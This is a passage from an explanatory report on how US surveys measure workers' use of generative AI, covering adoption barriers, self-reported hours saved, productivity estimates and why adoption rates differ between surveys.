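The highest predicted rate seems to be 61%, which four quite different occupations share. An occupation where 80% of workers use generative AI will therefore be under-predicted whatever its exposure score, so the 32-point gap for computer research scientists doesn't mean much. This limit doesn't explain the gap for the clerical jobs, which are near the top of the scale in exposure but near the bottom in use.

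Bick and colleagues explain such gaps with a model of adoption costs. Exposure scores try to predict the productivity gain from using AI for a task. A worker will use it only if that gain is at least as large as the obstacles:

*g*(task) ≥ *μ*(task) + *ξ*(worker) + *ε*(worker, task)

Here *g* is the productivity gain. The task barrier *μ* is the same for everyone who does the task, and might arise because the task involves confidential records. The personal barrier *ξ* is the same across all of a worker's tasks and may reflect weak computer skills, distrust of the software or lack of practice with it. The remaining barriers are captured by *ε*. For example, a person may find a chatbot easy to use for code but awkward for brainstorming. A task's adoption rate is the share of people doing it whose total barrier is no higher than the gain.

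Suppose generative AI would raise productivity by 30% both for drafting advertisements and for preparing patients' records. The task barrier is equivalent to 5% for the advertisements and 25% for the records, where privacy rules apply. Half of the workers are experienced users with no personal barrier, and the other half are beginners with a personal barrier of 10%. Everyone uses AI for the advertisements, because even a beginner's total barrier is 15%. Only the experienced users use it for the records, because the beginners' total barrier of 35% exceeds the productivity gain. The adoption rate is therefore 100% for the advertisements and 50% for the records, although the two tasks would have the same exposure score.

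Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers may lack complementary technology skills or have little incentive to experiment, and that standardized procedures, compliance rules and confidential data may restrict what they can do. The task results are consistent with such restrictions. Adoption was 7.9% for checking documents for accuracy or compliance, compared with a predicted 27.6%, and 4.9% for prescribing medical treatments or devices, compared with a predicted 25.5%.

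There is also some direct early evidence of barriers. In *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) surveyed 18,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations. The workers often cited employers' restrictions and the need for training as obstacles.

The RPS does not measure barriers to AI use. If workers in an occupation use AI less than its exposure score predicts, the cause could be the task, the workers or a score that was too high, and adoption rates alone don't show which. Receptionists, for example, spend part of their day greeting visitors in person, so AI may help them less than the score implies. Their employer may also have installed an AI phone system that answers routine calls, which would not make the receptionists AI users.

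The economists suggest autonomy as an explanation for unexpectedly high use in some jobs. A special education teacher can decide to plan lessons with a chatbot, and a chief executive can use one without asking permission. This explanation is less convincing for laundry and dry-cleaning workers, 49.0% of whom reported using generative AI, compared with a predicted 20.6%. Small samples may be part of the reason. An occupation with one in 500 workers would have about 28 respondents across the four waves, so each careless answer or wrongly coded job title would change its rate by more than three percentage points.

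### Comparative advantage in Germany

*Beyond Exposure* (Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a German study that also takes the price of labor into account, used a representative survey of employees linked to data on them and their workplaces. It found only a weak relationship between exposure scores and employees' reported use of AI.

Their explanation is that exposure measures what AI can do, while adoption depends on whether using it pays, given AI's productivity and cost and a particular worker's productivity and wage. Suppose a chatbot can draft a routine letter, and the license and the time needed to check the draft come to €8. The task and its exposure score are the same for a clerk and a lawyer, but the chatbot costs more than a clerk who writes the letter in a quarter of an hour for €6, and it saves money for a lawyer whose time on the letter costs €40.

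Lindenlaub and colleagues turned this idea into an index for each occupation. The index accounts for almost 60% of the variation in AI use across German occupations, compared with 14% for a model with exposure alone. The two approaches give substantially different results for about 30% of workers. If the theory is right, low use among receptionists and tellers may partly reflect the modest cost of their time, rather than poor skills or strict rules.

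The comparison between 60% and 14% favors the index, however, because the economists infer the cost of using AI for each task from workers' observed adoption. Part of the information in the index therefore comes from the behavior it is used to explain, whereas an exposure score doesn't use adoption data. A fairer test would estimate the costs from one year's data and use them to predict which occupations adopt AI the next year.

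The 14% is also far below the roughly 50% for the best scores in the RPS. But the German survey dates from 2024, when fewer people used generative AI, and the two studies differ in their questions and choice of exposure scores, so the gap may not mean that exposure matters less in Germany.

### Different people, same work

Most of the variation in generative AI use remains even among people who do the same task. Bick and colleagues used about 55,600 worker-task pairs to study what predicts whether a worker uses generative AI for a task. The task explains 11% of the variation. Adding age, sex, race and education raises this to 13%. Also accounting for each worker's general tendency to use AI raises it to 44%.

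Much of that jump reflects the split between users and non-users, since a person who never uses generative AI has a zero for every task. If 42% of workers use it, for a little under half of their tasks, the split alone accounts for about a third of the variation. The personal tendency also includes anything else that is constant for one person, such as an employer who pays for a license or bans chatbots. The 44% is therefore evidence that people differ a great deal, but not that the differences come from their character.

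One possible reason is that learning what a chatbot can do takes time, but someone who has learned it for one task can apply the knowledge to others. In the model, this experience would lower the personal barrier *ξ*.

Experienced users use generative AI for 0.4 more tasks than less experienced users, which fits this explanation, although enthusiasts may simply have started using it earlier. The economists call the difference a 9% increase because workers perform 4.7 tasks on average, but it is closer to a fifth of the two or three tasks for which users use AI.

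In a second test, Bick and colleagues looked for differences in people's work that might lead them to use AI regardless of their enthusiasm for it. Suppose Priya and Tom, two administrators, both schedule meetings. Priya also analyzes data and writes research reports, which many people use AI to do, while Tom also sorts mail and runs the switchboard, which few people use AI to do. If Priya is more likely than Tom to use AI for scheduling too, she may have learned how from her other tasks.

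The economists measured how strongly a worker's tasks encourage AI use by looking at adoption rates among other workers who perform the same tasks. This excludes the worker's own choices, so personal enthusiasm cannot raise the measure. Using this measure, they estimated that when the share of a person's other tasks done with AI rises by ten percentage points, the chance of using AI for a given task rises by five to seven points. A similar test suggests that use at work spreads to private life, since people whose tasks led them to use generative AI for their job were about 50 percentage points more likely to use it at home.

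These results depend on the assumption that people who like technology do the same tasks as their colleagues. But a manager might assign data analysis to an employee because she is good with software. The seven-point estimate doesn't adjust for occupation, and the five-point estimate compares people only within broad occupation groups. One such group, management, includes both chief executives and restaurant managers.

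Comparing people within detailed occupations would make the assumption much easier to accept. In an appendix, Bick and colleagues report that the estimate then falls to 1.3 points, with a margin of error of almost seven points either way. People in the same detailed occupation have task lists too similar for the method to work, and the economists call this version unreliable. The result does not refute the learning explanation, but the evidence for it is weakest among people with the most similar jobs.

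Education, age and sex add less than two points to the variation explained in these calculations, so they seem to matter little. That is hard to reconcile with other findings, including the RPS result that graduates are about twice as likely as other workers to use generative AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found that women in their 11 occupations were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used ChatGPT for work, and that younger workers and those with less experience in their profession were more likely to have used it. *From Exposure to Adoption* also documents a gender gap in Europe.

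Part of the gap in use between graduates and others disappears when people doing the same tasks are compared, because graduates more often have jobs that involve reading, writing and analysis. A gap between groups can be large enough to matter for inequality at work while doing little to predict whether a particular person uses the software. If half the workers in an occupation are women, and 42% of the women use ChatGPT compared with 58% of the men, sex explains less than 3% of the variation between individuals, despite the 16-point gap.

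## Estimating the work hours saved

Suppose a lawyer drafts a contract in three hours with a chatbot, and it would have taken four without one. The lawyer can report the three assisted hours by remembering last week, but to report the one hour saved, the lawyer has to estimate how long the contract would have taken without the chatbot.

### The savings question

The RPS reminds respondents how many hours they said they worked last week and asks them to imagine that week without generative AI. The question, as published by the St. Louis Fed, is "How many additional hours of work would you have needed" to get as much done. Only people who used generative AI for their job that week answer it. The answer brackets run from less than one additional hour to more than four, and non-users are counted as saving zero hours, according to the FRED notes by Bick and colleagues.

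In November 2024, when the team first asked the question, 33.0% of users said they had saved an hour or less, 26.4% two hours, 20.1% three hours and 20.5% four hours or more. People who used generative AI every workday were about three times as likely to report saving four hours or more as people who used it on one day (33.5% against 11.5%). The average saving was 5.4% of users' work hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week.

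Counting the lowest group at half an hour and the highest at exactly four gives an average of 2.1 hours, so hardly anyone is counted as saving much more than four hours in the published figure. If people in the top group actually saved eight hours on average, users would have saved about 7.3% of their work hours.

Savings across the whole workforce equal the share of their own hours that users save, multiplied by users' share of all work hours. If users and non-users work equally long weeks, 5.4% times the revised 26.4% of workers who had used generative AI that week is 1.4%. The St. Louis Fed had already published 1.4% in February 2025, when its figure for last-week use was only 21.8%, which would give 1.2%. The February calculation may also have counted savings for people who used generative AI for work but not in that particular week. The correction for question order raised the share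 of assisted hours by about a fifth but did not change the savings figure.

The series has since risen by about half. The last figure below comes from Harvard University's tracker and the others from FRED.

| Nov 2024 | Feb 2025 | May 2025 | Aug 2025 | Nov 2025 | Feb 2026 | May 2026 | Aug 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.1% |

Time savings per user have barely changed. Dividing the national share of work hours saved by the share of workers who used generative AI in the previous week gives savings of 5.3% of a user's hours in November 2024 and 5.5% in May 2026, so nearly all the growth in national savings came from additional users. In August 2026, the share of work hours assisted by generative AI fell by about a sixth, while hours saved hardly changed. A shift towards agents could explain this, but so could sampling error in a single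 survey wave.

### The Census Bureau's version

The March 2026 HTOPS included a very similar question for workers who had used AI in the previous week. It covered AI in general and, unlike the RPS brackets, let workers answer that AI saved no time or made the work take longer. The U.S. Census Bureau reports the results in *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*.

| Time saved in the last week | Share of last-week AI users |
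|---|---|
| More than four hours | 15% |
| Three to four hours | 15% |
| One to two hours | 31% |
| Less than an hour | 25% |
| None | 10% |
| Needed additional time | 3% |

About one user in eight saved no time (10%) or lost some (3%). In the RPS, these users can presumably choose only the lowest bracket, which slightly overstates savings. If they were all counted as saving half an hour a week, and those who lost time actually lost an hour, the average user's savings would be too high by about six minutes a week.

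The Census answers also allow a rough check on the national figure. If the top group is again counted as saving four hours, the average user saved about 1.7 hours, or 4.3% of a 40-hour week. About 55% of workers had used AI for at least one of the tasks on the survey's list, and 70% of those had done so in the previous week. These figures imply that AI saved about 1.6% of all work hours, compared with 2.2% in the RPS that spring. The two estimates are fairly close, given that the surveys define the technology differently.

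### The gain per hour of use

In the appendix to *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick and colleagues use the savings to estimate how much more productive people are while they use the software. They treat each hour saved as an extra hour of labor and weight it by the worker's wage, since in a competitive market someone who earns twice as much should produce twice as much per hour. Let *w* be a worker's wage, *h* the hours worked, *a* the hours assisted and *s* the hours saved. In November 2024:

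Wage-weighted savings = (sum of *w* × *s*) ÷ (sum of *w* × *h*) = 2.1%

Wage-weighted assisted share = (sum of *w* × *a*) ÷ (sum of *w* × *h*) = 7.0%

Gain per hour of use = 2.1% ÷ 7.0% = 0.30

By this estimate, people get 30% more done in each hour they use generative AI, so an hour's work with it would otherwise take an hour and 18 minutes. The economists first published a figure of 33%.

They note that 30% is similar to the average gain of 27% in randomized experiments by Cui and colleagues, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, Noy and Zhang, and Peng and colleagues. This is somewhat reassuring because experiments compare people who have the software with people who don't, instead of asking users to imagine working without it.

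However, the match is partly luck, because the 7.0% is the midpoint of a wide range. If that range is proportionally as wide as the one reconstructed earlier for unweighted hours (1.9% to 6.4%), the gain per hour could be between 20% and about 65%.

The top savings bracket also distorts the ratio. Someone in that bracket who uses a chatbot for more than four hours every workday is counted as having about 30 assisted hours a week but only a little over four hours saved. That implies a gain of about 14%, however much time the person really saved. This may be why heavy users seem to save less time per assisted hour. Across occupations, the St. Louis Fed found that a ten-point increase in the share of work hours assisted by AI came with an increase of only 1.7 points in time saved. Workers saved about 0.2 hours per assisted hour in computer and mathematical jobs, compared with 0.3 in personal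 services.

### From saved hours to output

If workers get 2.1% more done, output does not necessarily rise by 2.1%, because production also requires buildings, machines and other capital. Bick and colleagues use a standard formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function, in which the percentage rise in output is the percentage rise in labor multiplied by labor's share of costs. They take a labor share of 0.57 from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who adjusted it for exposure to AI:

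Rise in output = 0.57 × 2.1% = 1.2%

The first published estimate was 1.1%. Both figures are relative to an economy without generative AI, so they are one-off increases in the level of output, not annual growth rates. The economists have not published a wage-weighted figure for 2026. If wage-weighted savings were still about one and a half times the unweighted ones, the 2.2% saving for May 2026 would correspond to about 1.8% more output.

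The formula assumes that workers spend all the time they save on additional production within their job, and that capital, hours worked and the general efficiency of the economy stay the same. Bick and colleagues call the result a potential gain. The St. Louis Fed notes that it might not materialize because workers whose employers don't know they finish sooner may spend the saved time on leisure at work.

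### Perceived and measured time

All these calculations depend on workers' judgments of how long their work would have taken without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested such judgments in a randomized trial for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Sixteen software developers completed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task, and the developers logged how long it took.

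Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

These developers' answers were no less plausible than those in the RPS, where a 30% gain per hour means that tasks take about 23% less time. Suppose one of the developers spent 20 hours in a week on tasks with AI and believed it had cut the time by 20%. The developer would have told the RPS that the work would have taken 25 hours without AI. Based on the trial's average, it would have taken about 17. The survey would have recorded a saving of more than four hours, although AI had added about three hours to the work.

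It would be a mistake to apply that gap to the whole workforce, because the developers knew their code unusually well and the tools date from early 2025. METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 and estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for ten of the original developers and by 4% for 47 new ones, though both estimates are also compatible with a slowdown of up to 9%. The true savings are probably larger, because 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. Developers who believe AI speeds them up may well be right by now, but the 2025 trial shows that people can misjudge even whether AI helps or slows them.

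In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) located the error more precisely, using short tasks such as adding two numbers or naming five Olympic medalists. One group predicted how long the tasks would take, and another group did them.

| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Saving | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

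People estimated accurately how long the tasks would take without AI, but expected the AI-assisted work to take half as long as it did. They seem to have overlooked the time needed to write the prompt (49 seconds on average) and read the answer (another 38 seconds). On the easier versions of the tasks, people took ten seconds longer with AI than without it.

This is partly reassuring about the RPS, because its question is mainly about unaided time. But to work out the time saved, respondents also need to know how long the work took with AI. The survey reminds them of their total hours for the week, but not of the hours they spent on the tasks they used AI for. The comparison is also limited because Yu and colleagues asked for predictions, while the RPS asks people to look back, and because workers presumably use chatbots mostly for tasks longer than a minute and a half.

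Experience with AI did not correct the error. In another experiment by Yu and colleagues, people who had just done two tasks with AI believed more strongly than others that it was faster, and they chose it more often for the next tasks (44.5% against 27.7%). This may be because people mistake ease for speed. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), a closely related study of 1,237 people, found that participants reported less effort with AI even though they took as long as they did without it.

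Even an accurate estimate of time saved can overstate the benefit. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, most of them recruited through its own contacts and public directories. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR suggests that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard that would take days by hand but matters little to the project. RPS respondents estimate how long "the same amount of work" would have taken without AI, so a worker who built such a dashboard could truthfully report saving more than four hours.

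### Unchanged hours and pay in Denmark

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked a late 2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers to monthly administrative records of their pay and hours, which do not depend on anyone's judgment. The workers came from 7,000 workplaces and the same 11 exposed occupations as in the economists' earlier study, including software developers, teachers and office clerks.

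Chatbot users earned more than similar non-users, by about 9% where employers encouraged use and 4% where they didn't, but they had also earned more before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The economists therefore compared changes in earnings rather than levels, a method called difference-in-differences. If a user's pay rose from 100 to 110 after the release and a similar non-user's rose from 92 to 101, both gained about 10%, so the estimated effect of the chatbot is close to zero.

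The estimates for earnings and recorded hours were both close to zero, and precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect on earnings among daily users or among people who reported saving more than an hour on each day of use. Total employment at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not change relative to other workplaces.

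Yet the same users reported saving about 3% of their work hours, ranging from 0.7% for teachers to 6.1% for marketing professionals. These findings are compatible because workers can save time on tasks without working fewer hours. A marketing assistant with a 37-hour contract who finishes a campaign two hours early normally starts on something else, so the records still show 37 hours and the same salary.

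A 3% time saving would have raised earnings by more than 2% only if employers had passed on more than two thirds of it as higher pay within two years. It would have cut recorded hours by more than 2% only if workers had taken more than two thirds of it as time off. The Danish results are therefore weak evidence on whether an average saving of 3% is real. They are harder to reconcile with the claims of workers who report the largest savings, because an hour is an eighth of a working day, and even a small part of that should eventually raise someone's pay.

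Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that workers may overestimate their savings, but doubt that this is the full explanation, because 97.7% of users reported that chatbots had not affected their earnings. This is weak support for the savings estimates, because people can report their pay correctly while misjudging how long a task would have taken without a chatbot.

The study also does not measure output, because the available firm accounts end in 2022. It compares users with non-users, so it would miss an effect that reached both groups equally, although almost no non-users reported any change in their earnings.

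### Where the saved time goes

If workers fill the saved time with useful work, output can rise even though hours and pay stay the same. Among the Danish users who saved time, who could give several answers, about 85% said they spent it on other tasks, about 30% on more of the same task, and fewer than 10% on breaks or leisure. In the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*, businesses in its district also reported that AI helped them expand output with their existing staff.

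However, some of those other tasks exist only because of AI. Humlum and Vestergaard asked what new work chatbots had created, and about 35% of the AI-related tasks consisted of checking AI output or making sure that AI use followed the rules. Many teachers, for example, now had to detect homework written by AI, and an hour saved on lesson plans but spent on this doesn't increase the amount of teaching.

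Evidence from South Korea points more towards workers taking the saved time as leisure. For the Bank of Korea study *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) asked 5,512 workers how generative AI had changed the time needed for each of their main tasks. Users saved an average of 3.8% of their working time, or 1.4% averaged across all workers, although about half of users saved almost nothing. Respondents also rated their current output against a baseline of 100 before generative AI. The correlation between time saved and the change in output was 0.008, so people who saved more time did not tend to report producing more.

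Suh and Oh conclude that workers take the gains mainly as leisure on the job, but their figures only partly support this. The share of users' time at work that went to leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points, about a third of the reported saving. A correlation near zero also does not show whether output rose on average, and would be expected if people estimated one or both quantities poorly.

The two surveys' results may also differ because their questions did. The Danish workers had to say outright that they used the saved time for breaks, which few people like to admit. The Korean workers reported their total hours at work and their hours of actual work, so the economists could calculate the difference. Neither study gives a reliable figure for the share of saved time that becomes output, and the 1.2% estimate for the United States assumes the share is 100%.

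### Savings and productivity by industry

If saved hours become output, productivity should have grown faster in industries whose workers save more time. According to SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) found this pattern in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*. An additional percentage point of time savings was associated with productivity growth 2.7 points faster than the industry's pre-pandemic trend. The correlation was 0.32, and the economists stress that it does not prove causation.

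A correlation of 0.32 means that time savings account for about 10% of the variation in productivity growth between industries. If the calculation covered about 20 industries, a correlation at least that strong would turn up by chance about one time in six. The savings figures for small industries are also very noisy, which tends to hide any real relationship.

The effect also seems too large. If workers save 1% of their hours and use all the saved time to produce more, output per hour should rise by about 1%, or by 0.57% with the labor share that Bick and colleagues use. The 2.7% increase is three to five times as large as these predictions. Either workers greatly underestimate their savings, or the industries that save the most time, such as information and professional services, were also growing faster for other reasons.

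The economists calculate that US labor productivity grew by 2.16% a year between late 2022 and mid-2025, compared with 1.43% a year from 2015 to 2019. By mid-2025, productivity was about 1.9 points above the earlier trend. If workers had put all the time they reported saving in mid-2025 into production, the savings would be equal to about 1.5% of output, and generative AI could explain most of the productivity gain above trend. If only a third of that time became output, generative AI would explain about a quarter of the gain.

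The timing is inconclusive. The Kansas City Fed notes that the acceleration coincides with the arrival of generative AI, but its trend line for the period starts in the third quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT was available. A better test, following the Danish example, would check whether the industries that now report the largest savings were already outpacing others before their workers had chatbots.

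## Why surveys of workers give different adoption rates

The Census Bureau's household survey found that 55% of US workers had used AI on the job by March 2026. The RPS put the work adoption rate at 45.2% two months later, and Pew Research Center had put it at 38% in February. Most of the gap comes from differences in what the surveys asked. All three asked workers about their own use, so counting firms instead of people doesn't explain it.

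### Six surveys of one workforce

*Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp) reports that half of employees in Gallup's February survey used AI in their role at least a few times a year. Pew's 38% comes from *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026), and the exact wording of its question is in *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (Pew Research Center, 2026). For *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) copied the RPS question into their own quarterly survey. In July, Ipsos surveyed 1,103 employed adults for Epoch AI, and 469 of them (42.5%, unweighted) had used AI at least partly for work in the past seven days.

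The first table shows whom each survey reached.

| Survey | Date | Sample | Recruitment | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPS | May 2026 | About 3,500 workers | Paid online volunteers (Qualtrics) | Employed, aged 18–64 |
| HTOPS | March 2026 | About 30,000 households* | Census Bureau household sample | Workers aged 18+ |
| Gallup | February 4–19, 2026 | 23,717 employees | Standing panel, random sampling | Employees of organizations, aged 18+ |
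| Pew Research Center | February 17–23, 2026 | – | Standing panel, random postal addresses | Adults working for pay |
| Hartley and colleagues | Late 2025 | About 4,200 people per wave | Draw from an online panel (Dynata) | Workers aged 18+ |
| Epoch AI and Ipsos | July 10–19, 2026 | 1,103 workers | Standing panel, random postal addresses | Employed, aged 18+ |

*June 2025 wave, from Census Bureau's *New Data Released From Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey* (2026), which labels the survey experimental.

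The second shows what they asked.

| Survey | Question | Recall period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPS | "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" | None | 45.2% (40.5% in August) |
| HTOPS | Whether they have used AI for each of 11 job tasks | None stated | 55% for at least one |
| Gallup | How often they use AI in their role | Usual frequency | 50% a few times a year or more (53% in August) |
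| Pew Research Center | "Do you ever use" AI chatbots "for tasks at work" | Ever | 38% |
| Hartley and colleagues | "Do you use generative AI for your job?" | None | Mid-to-high 30s |
| Epoch AI and Ipsos | Whether they used AI at least partly for work | Past seven days | 42.5% |

### "AI" or "generative AI"

The U.S. Census Bureau's HTOPS describes AI as the ability of computer systems to perform "tasks typically associated with human intelligence" and gives the same examples as the Bureau's 2023 question to firms. Ten-year-old dictation software fits that description. Gallup also asks about AI in general. Pew's question is narrower than the RPS's because it covers only chatbots "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot". A designer who uses only an image generator should therefore answer no to Pew and yes to the RPS.

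Surveys that define AI more broadly report higher adoption, but the definitions probably affect the results less than their wording suggests, because by 2026 most workers seem to think of generative AI when they hear "AI", whatever definition the survey gives them. The most common uses in HTOPS are searching for information or technical help (37% of workers), writing (32%), generating ideas (32%) and summarizing or translating (31%). Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* gives a similar list for Gallup's AI users in the second quarter, with writing and editing first at 51%. People use chatbots for all of these tasks.

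### One question or a list of tasks

In HTOPS, 55% of workers report using AI for at least one listed task, though fewer than 40% report even the most common one. A list of tasks helps people remember when they have used AI. For example, a store manager who answers no to "Do you use AI for your job?" may recall, on reading "write communications", that she used a chatbot to draft last month's notice about holiday hours.

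A list also gives careless respondents more chances to be wrong. If 1% of non-users tick each of 11 tasks by mistake, and the mistakes are independent, about 10% of non-users will be counted as users. If half of the workforce doesn't use AI, that adds about five points to the adoption rate. To guard against such errors, Epoch AI and Ipsos include a made-up AI service in their lists of products, and Ipsos removes anyone who claims to use it, according to Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026).

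Both effects raise the measured adoption rate, and nobody has tested how much each contributes. The Census Bureau could test this by giving a random half of its respondents the single RPS question.

Adoption rates for individual tasks also depend on which workers are asked about them. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that 46% of workers who analyze data use AI for it, as do 39% of those who read work documents. The closest tasks in the RPS had rates of 57.5% and 61.3%. Epoch AI asked everyone about the same ten tasks, while the RPS shows a task only to people in occupations where it is important. A bus driver who reads a memo once a week without AI can lower Epoch AI's rate for reading documents, but would probably never be shown the equivalent RPS task. The RPS task is also limited to reading for technical information.

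### Ever, in the past year or last week

Gallup's February survey found that 50% of employees used AI at least a few times a year, 28% at least a few times a week and 13% daily. The 50% excludes people who answered "once a year" or "less than once a year", two of the options listed in The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026). Pew's "ever" category would include them.

A longer recall period should never lower the rate by itself, but surveys seldom differ only in their recall periods. *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports that 39% of employed people in November 2025 were using AI tools in their job or had done so in the previous twelve months. The RPS found 40.7% that month with a present-tense question and no recall period, and Gallup found 46% that quarter.

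Adoption rates also depend on whether a survey asks how often workers usually use AI or whether they used it in a particular week. Ipsos ran two surveys on the same panel about a month apart. In June 2026, about three in ten workers said they used AI at work at least weekly, according to NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026). In the July survey for Epoch AI, 42.5% had used it in the past seven days. These figures can both be right, because the second also includes people who use AI less than weekly but happened to use it that week. Suppose that 30 workers in 100 use AI every week and another 25 use it every other week. In any given week, about half of those 25 will have used it, so the past-week figure will be 42 or 43, even though only 30 are weekly users.

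That explanation may not account for the whole difference, because the samples also differed. Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* describes the June sample as people aged 18 to 75 who had a job or were "marginally attached to the workforce", so some of them were not working. The July sample included only employed people and had no upper age limit.

### Which workers

The RPS only covers workers up to age 64, while the other five surveys include older workers, who use AI less. If people over 64 make up 7% of the workforce and are half as likely to use generative AI as younger workers, including them would lower the RPS figure for May from 45.2% to about 43.6%. The age limit therefore raises the RPS figure slightly relative to the others, but it cannot explain why the HTOPS figure is higher still.

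Gallup interviews people who work for organizations, which leaves out many of the self-employed, while Epoch AI counts freelancing and running one's own business as work. It is hard to guess whether including the self-employed raises or lowers the adoption rate, because they include both web designers and house cleaners.

### Volunteers or random samples

If volunteer panels attract people who are keen on software, they should give higher adoption rates than the random samples of Gallup, Pew and Ipsos. But those random samples could also overstate adoption, because some people decline the invitation and those who accept may be keener on technology.

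The surveys of 2026 don't settle how much the RPS's reliance on volunteers affects its results. Pew's 38% is about five points below the RPS figure for the same month (43.4%). That could be because volunteers inflate the RPS figure, or because Pew asked only about chatbots. Epoch AI's July figure of 42.5% is about three points above the RPS figure for last-week use in May (39.2%), even though it comes from a random sample by Ipsos. That gap is about the largest that sampling error alone could produce, and weighting might change Epoch AI's figure slightly. Still, if volunteers inflated the RPS figure by a large amount, one would expect a random sample to find a smaller share of recent users.

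Hartley and colleagues describe their sample as a "probabilistic draw" from Dynata, a company that runs online survey panels, but the people on those panels are volunteers. Their survey is the closest match to the RPS in both recruitment and wording, but its adoption rate for late 2025 was in the mid-to-high 30s percent, compared with 40.7% in the RPS.

Screening questions may explain the difference between the two surveys. Hartley and colleagues first ask whether people have heard of generative AI, then whether they have used it, and end the survey for anyone who answers no to either. Only the remaining people reach the question about their job. The RPS also used to ask about awareness first, until its experiment with question order led to a correction of five to six points. An error of that size would more than account for the difference. Weighting may also contribute, since Hartley and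 colleagues adjust for a few broad groups by age, sex, education and race, while the RPS also adjusts for occupation and many other characteristics.

### Reluctance and eagerness to admit use

Some workers have reasons to hide their use of AI. In the New York Fed's survey, 11% of employed people said that their employer prohibits AI tools. Others have reasons to exaggerate their use, since firms increasingly consider employees' AI adoption in performance reviews, according to Hartley and colleagues. Allen suggests that this bias has probably reversed over the past few years, from reluctance to report AI use when companies were worried about security to pressure to report it, especially among senior leaders.

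Employers don't see the answers to these surveys, and most respondents fill in a web form with no interviewer present, which should weaken both motives for misreporting. But the bias could distort trends more than levels. If workers who hid their chatbot use in 2024 now report it, measured adoption rises without any change in behaviour.

A list experiment can test whether respondents are hiding their AI use. Researchers show a random half of respondents four harmless activities and ask only how many they did last week. The other half see the same four plus "used AI for work". If the first group averages 1.8 activities and the second 2.25, about 45% used AI for work, and no individual has had to admit it. None of the six surveys reports such a test.

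### Converting to a common recall period

HTOPS asked AI users how often they had used it in the last week. Of the 55% who had used AI for at least one task, 24% had used it every day, 46% on at least one day but not every day, and 30% not at all. This makes it possible to convert the headline figure into last-week use and daily use:

Last-week use = 55% × (24% + 46%) = 38.5%

Daily use = 55% × 24% = 13.2%

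The first result is close to the RPS figure of 39.2% for May, and even closer to the roughly 38% that the RPS would probably have found in March. In both November 2025 and May 2026, about 87% of the people who used generative AI for their job had used it in the previous week. Applying that share to the February adoption rate of 43.4% gives 37.6%.

Gallup's answers give only a range for the share of workers who used AI in the last seven days. Nearly all of the 28% who use it at least a few times a week would have done so. Another 22% use it a few times a month or a few times a year. If "a few" means three and the days are random, the chance of having used it in a particular week is 55% for someone in the monthly group and 6% for someone in the yearly group. Last-week use is then between 29% and 40%, depending on how the 22% divides between the two groups.

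Gallup reports a daily-use rate of 13%. Hartley and colleagues find that about a third of their users work with generative AI five days a week. With an adoption rate in the mid-to-high 30s, that implies a daily-use rate of about 12%.

| Survey | Headline rate | Last-week use | Daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPS, November 2025 | 40.7% | 35.2% | 12% |
| Hartley and colleagues, late 2025 | Mid-to-high 30s | – | About 12% |
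| Gallup, February 2026 | 50% | 29–40% | 13% |
| HTOPS, March 2026 | 55% | 38.5% | 13% |
| RPS, May 2026 | 45.2% | 39.2% | – |
| Epoch AI and Ipsos, July 2026 | – | 42.5% | – |

The headline rates differ by almost 20 points, while the four figures for daily use are within about a point of each other. The surveys differ mainly in how many occasional users they find. In HTOPS, 16.5% of all workers had used AI for their job but not in the last week, compared with 6% in the RPS. This 10.5-point difference accounts for the whole gap between the HTOPS and RPS headline rates. A task list would be expected to produce such a difference, because it reminds people of things they did once, months ago.

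### Why the match may partly be luck

The conversion puts both surveys on the same recall period but doesn't remove their other differences. The Census Bureau's broad definition of AI still raises its figure, because someone who uses voice recognition every day also counts as having used AI in the last week. Including workers over 64 lowers the figure, perhaps by about a point. The RPS's use of volunteers may make its figure too high, while people overlooking AI that runs inside other software may make it too low. If each of these errors is two or three points, they could cancel out, leaving a gap of less than one point, or add up to a gap of several points.

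How closely the HTOPS and RPS figures match also depends on the RPS wave. The HTOPS figure is more than three points higher than the RPS figure for November 2025 (35.2%). In August 2026, when the RPS adoption rate fell to 40.5%, last-week use in the RPS was probably about 35% again.

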